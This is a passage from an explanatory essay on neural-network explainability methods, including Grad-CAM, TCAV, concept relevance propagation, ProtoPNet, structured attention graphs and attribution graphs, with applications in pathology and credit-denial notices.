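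Professional advice has begun to reflect these differences. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of networks that analyse tissue images, and recommends choosing a method according to the question. Grad-CAM can help to check whether a network focused on the tumour or on a pen mark on the slide. To find out whether that region influences the prediction, a pathologist needs a test such as occlusion, preferably with blurred or neighbouring tissue in place of a black square. To explain why the network made a prediction, the review recommends methods that use medical concepts or similar cases, as well as SHAP where the features already have a medical meaning, such as cell density.

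They also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method, along with any disagreement between them. This is sensible because a single map can reflect the quirks of its method. Their advice to confirm maps with deletion, insertion or ROAR needs more care, because ROAR doesn't test the network that a hospital has bought.

Innani and colleagues say that heatmaps are useful for exploration and debugging but insufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval. They add that American and European regulators don't specify how much evidence about explanations is enough, and they call for studies of how pathologists use explanations in their daily work. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies and observed that researchers often choose an interpretability method without considering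 its weaknesses.

Some people think a medical model doesn't need an explanation. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered good performance and reliability on new patients essential but explainability only recommended. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports a similar argument, that doctors use many treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that trials show a benefit. Innani and colleagues take a middle position and consider explanations most valuable for new systems and high-stakes decisions. Heatmaps helped little in the trial with biased models, so a hospital would be unwise to accept them in place of testing a model on its own patients.

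### Telling an applicant why a lender said no

Lenders face a more specific demand than hospitals. In the United States, the federal Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the rule's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but they don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

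The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for income and 30 for payment history. If all applicants average 35 and 40, her largest shortfall is 15 points for income. If people who only just qualified average 25 and 45, it is 15 points for payment history. The two methods give different main reasons, and both are acceptable.

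For a scorecard that adds up points, these shortfalls are the applicant's Shapley values with the sign reversed, if the same group is used as the reference, so a Shapley ranking can supply the required list. With a more complex model, marginal sampling is safer, because a notice based on conditional sampling could list a factor that the model doesn't use.

An applicant may reasonably want to know more than the lender must disclose in the notice, above all what she could change to get the loan. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that she can't safely infer this from a Shapley value, but the lender could test it by rerunning the model with a higher income or fewer recent accounts.

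## Methods that also show what the network recognised

Students learned bird species faster from labelled arrows than from heatmaps, probably because the labelled arrows named a property as well as showing its location. Researchers have tried to get similar information from networks. Some methods show which combinations of regions are enough for the network to make its prediction, while others use example pictures or named concepts to show what the network responded to in each region. These methods explain more than a heatmap does, and two clearly helped people in controlled studies, but most also rely on attribution.

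### Several regions, each enough for the label

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which each of three regions is enough on its own for a VGG network to recognise the bird with high confidence. A heatmap has only one number per patch, so it can't show that any one of the three regions is enough.

To find such regions, they divide a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. A set of patches is sufficient if the network, shown only those patches, gives the label at least 90 per cent of the probability it gives for the whole picture. They look for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose a patch. There are far too many sets to try them all, so they use a procedure called beam search:

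1. Start with the patches that a heatmap ranks highest, each as a set of its own.
2. Extend every set in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the network on all the extended sets, with the rest of the picture set to zero, and keep the few with the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the sets are sufficient.

For 80 per cent of the 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the search found that ten or fewer patches, at most a fifth of the picture, were enough. When Grad-CAM chose the patches, ten were enough for only about half.

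It is less clear how often a picture has several separate sufficient regions. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per picture that share no patches. But in their breakdown, 79 per cent of pictures have one such region and 18 per cent have two to four, which would make the average about 1.2. If the breakdown is right, a single map leaves out another sufficient region in roughly one picture in six.

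A structured attention graph displays the results. Its top level shows up to three sufficient sets of patches that overlap as little as possible. Each set branches down into the sets that remain after removing one patch, with the network's probability for each. The branching continues until the probability falls below 40 per cent.

Such a graph would distinguish the two networks that had identical Shapley values for a picture with two wheels. If "bicycle" and "unicycle" are the only categories, both networks give "bicycle" a probability of 88 per cent when both wheels are visible. Covering one wheel lowers the probability to 5 per cent in the first network and 73 per cent in the second.

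In a user study, 60 students saw two partly covered versions of a picture and had to say which one the network would label more confidently. Students given a graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5.4 for another heatmap method. Guessing would give 5. The students with graphs took longer to answer but, unlike those with heatmaps, were less confident when they were wrong.

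This is a large gain, but the task suited the graphs, which list the network's probabilities for partly covered pictures. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. In a test with 40 more participants, scores were significantly lower without this feature or without the graph's lower levels. The study shows that people can use the graph to predict how combinations of patches in one picture affect the network's probabilities, but not that they could predict the label of a new picture, because they can't tell from the graph whether the network recognised the goldfinch's wing by its colour or its pattern.

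### Testing a concept that people choose

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measure how a class score depends on a property that people can name. Their method is called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user takes these steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one experiment, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
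2. Run the pictures through the network and record the activations in one layer. Each picture becomes a point with one coordinate per unit.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept direction v.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the direction of stripes.
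5. Report the share of zebra photographs in which S is positive.

In a layer with two units, the gradient might be (3, −1) and the concept direction (0.6, 0.8). Then S is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra images, the TCAV score is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if S were tiny for every image, because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of S.

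Any collection of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Users therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a misleading result that dots mattered for predicting zebras.

TCAV can help explain a mistake. A network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. A kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease had a relatively high TCAV score for the mild grade. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would want the network to give this sign less weight for mild cases. A heatmap might have highlighted the same spot on the retina, but it wouldn't have identified the sign.

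Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks on photographs with captions such as "cab" written on them, varying how often the captions were right. They then measured accuracy on photographs without captions to see how much each network relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores matched these results closely. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52 per cent of the time, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. None of them saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how much TCAV would have helped.

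A TCAV score describes a whole category, so it doesn't explain why a particular photograph got its label. It covers only the concepts that someone thought to test, so it is little help in finding a shortcut that nobody suspects.

### One heatmap for each internal unit

Concept relevance propagation starts with the network's own units, so nobody has to guess the concepts in advance. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* builds it on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer. At a chosen layer, concept relevance propagation keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the others to zero, and continues down to the pixels to produce a heatmap for that channel alone. If a layer's three channels have relevances of 3, 2 and −1, the values in their respective heatmaps add up to 3, 2 and −1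 under the basic rule. Adding the three heatmaps together gives the ordinary heatmap, whose values total 4.

To show what a channel responds to, the method finds the pictures in a collection for which the channel had the most relevance, and displays only the relevant part of each. It uses relevance instead of activation because a channel can be highly active without affecting the label.

For an image of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. The separate heatmaps and examples suggested that the network had responded to a red spot and black eyes on the head, but that the dotted texture of the body contributed most.

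The method can also show why a network chose one label over another when both depend on the same region. Four channels in a VGG-16 network responded to buttons. In a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For "laptop", the signs of the contributions were almost reversed. A heatmap that marked the buttons in both pictures would not show this difference.

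In the method's user study, people looked at explanations of two networks, one of which had learned to use a black border around the picture. They had to say whether the border had influenced the prediction. Each explanation method had its own group of 25 people, recruited online. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the five methods:

| Explanation | Network that used the border | Network that didn't |
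|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This is good evidence of a benefit, because the second network served as a control. But the participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study doesn't show that they would have discovered it on their own. In more than a quarter of the cases where the network didn't use the border, they said it did. Participants rated this method the least clear of the five. Those given Integrated Gradients were the most confident and did worst.

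### Scores built from stored examples

Another approach is to design the network so that its calculation is the explanation, but this doesn't always show what the network recognised. The vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* computes each class score as a sum of contributions from the patches, so its heatmap adds up to the score. The heatmap shows how much each patch contributed, but not what the network recognised in it.

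To show what the network recognised, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) use stored examples in *This Looks Like That*. Their network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. Rudin, who co-wrote the paper, recommends this kind of model in place of explanations added afterwards.

Convolutional layers first turn the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each described by a list of at least 128 numbers. Each prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet finds the position closest to the prototype and converts the distance d into a similarity:

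s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε is small and keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4. The class score is then a weighted sum:

S(c) = Σ w(c, j) s(j)

where the sum runs over all the prototypes j. For 200 species of birds, Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per species. During training, they replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of its species, as the network represents it. They also push the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero.

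For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the head to a stored head with a similarity of 6.5 and the wing to a stored wing with a similarity of 4.4. With weights of 1, these two matches would add 10.9 points to the score. Users can also see the matches for any other species and compare the evidence for two labels. The network adds up these similarities to compute the score, whereas an attribution method would have to reconstruct their influence.

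The design had only a small effect on accuracy. On cropped bird pictures, ProtoPNet was up to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network when built on VGG, and up to 3.5 points less accurate when built on ResNet or DenseNet. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8 per cent, about as good as some of the best networks of the time. On uncropped pictures, three combined reached 80.8 per cent, while the best competitor listed in the paper reached 86.5.

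### When "this" doesn't look like "that"

The explanation only makes sense to people if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to them. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, show that the network can give high similarity scores to patches that look different and low scores to patches that look alike. After they added noise too faint for people to see to pictures of birds, ProtoPNet matched a stored patch of a head to a bird's stomach with a high similarity score, and still labelled the bird correctly.

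In their other, more realistic experiment, they saved the pictures of half of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEGs and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. It matched compressed test pictures to its prototypes as hoped. When they used the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people, the similarities fell sharply. The network had learned to use traces of the compression as a shortcut, but its explanation still showed one head next to another.

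Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that training on altered pictures made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat.

The problem also occurs with unaltered pictures. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) asked people whether matched patches showed similar things. They said yes for 40 per cent of ProtoPNet's matches, and for 43 per cent with the best method tested. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied both ProtoPNet and a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, along with two heatmap methods, with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to use the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they were right only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per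 cent for guessing.

Several researchers have responded by making the prototypes more specific. *This Looks Like Those* (2023), by Ma, Zhao and colleagues, again including Chen and Rudin, shows several training patches for each prototype, with comparable accuracy. If the patches share only a shade of blue, users can work out that the colour matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) keeps ProtoPNet's prototypes and adds a separate explanation of them.

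In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers on prototype networks and consider the gap between human and computed similarity unresolved. Users who are shown several patches must still infer the concept, and a method that separates out colour does not explain shape or texture. Users learn more from prototypes than from a heatmap because they see an example of what the network matched, but they still need an explanation of the match.

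### Attribution between internal features

Researchers can also apply attribution to the steps inside a network. As in layer-wise relevance propagation, they multiply each unit's activation by the weight of its connection to the next unit. Repeating this layer by layer produces a graph of the intermediate steps between the input and the label. Concept relevance propagation can produce a simple version of this graph. In a photograph of a bee-eater, it traced a channel that responds to animals on branches back to channels in lower layers that respond to wood and colourful feathers.

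Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes such graphs hard to read. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a second model to imitate parts of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using millions of features that are easier to interpret than single units. They named features by looking at the texts that activated them, and calculated how much each feature contributed to others.

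One of their examples is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas. The Texas features and features for capitals then contributed to features that favour "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

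This method shows how the model reached its answer as well as which words mattered. A heatmap over the sentence could have highlighted "Dallas" and "capital" without revealing that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. But Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method keeps the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model passed information from one word to another. The second model reproduces the original imperfectly, and part of the calculation remains in the graph as unexplained error. The example comes from a language model, so it doesn't show that the method would work as well for an image classifier.

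### Inherited errors and the names of concepts

The search for structured attention graphs uses a heatmap to decide which patches to try. If the heatmap gives a dog's black nose no score, the search may never try it. The sets of patches it finds are still sufficient for the network's prediction, because the search checks each one by running the network on it, but it can miss other sufficient sets.

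The errors can be worse in TCAV, which uses the gradient of a class score. Suppose v is the concept direction for stripes, with length 1, in the last layer before the class scores, and we add 10v to the weights of every category. For any input, this changes every class score by the same amount, so no probability changes. But S rises by 10 for every category. With gradients of ordinary size, stripes would then get the maximum TCAV score of 1 for zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Subtracting one category's S from another's would remove the error.

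Concept relevance propagation uses the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, so it can also give different relevances for two networks with identical outputs. ProtoPNet computes its score without attribution, but it needs a kind of saliency map to display a prototype. It enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the training picture and draws a box around the top 5 per cent of pixels. As with Grad-CAM, each grid position can depend on a much larger part of the picture than the area it covers, so the network may have matched something outside the box.

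A concept's name can be wrong even when the attribution is right. For a photograph of a safe with a watermark, concept relevance propagation found a channel that responded to the watermark. The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so "thin white strokes" would be a better name for it than "watermark detector", which the photograph alone might suggest. Removing the channel could make the network worse at recognising those other categories. When the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but wasn't decisive.

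TCAV has the same difficulty, because the user's pictures determine the direction. Kim and colleagues learned a direction from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, so the direction labelled "CEO" seems to have included suits or ties.

*DisParQ* (2026) tested whether people understand a concept the way the network uses it, by showing 120 participants a learned concept and asking which of four regions in a new picture the network would match to it. A developer can more directly test the name she has given a channel. If she has called it "floppy ears", she can cover the ears in one photograph and add floppy ears to another, then check whether the channel's activation and the class score change as expected.
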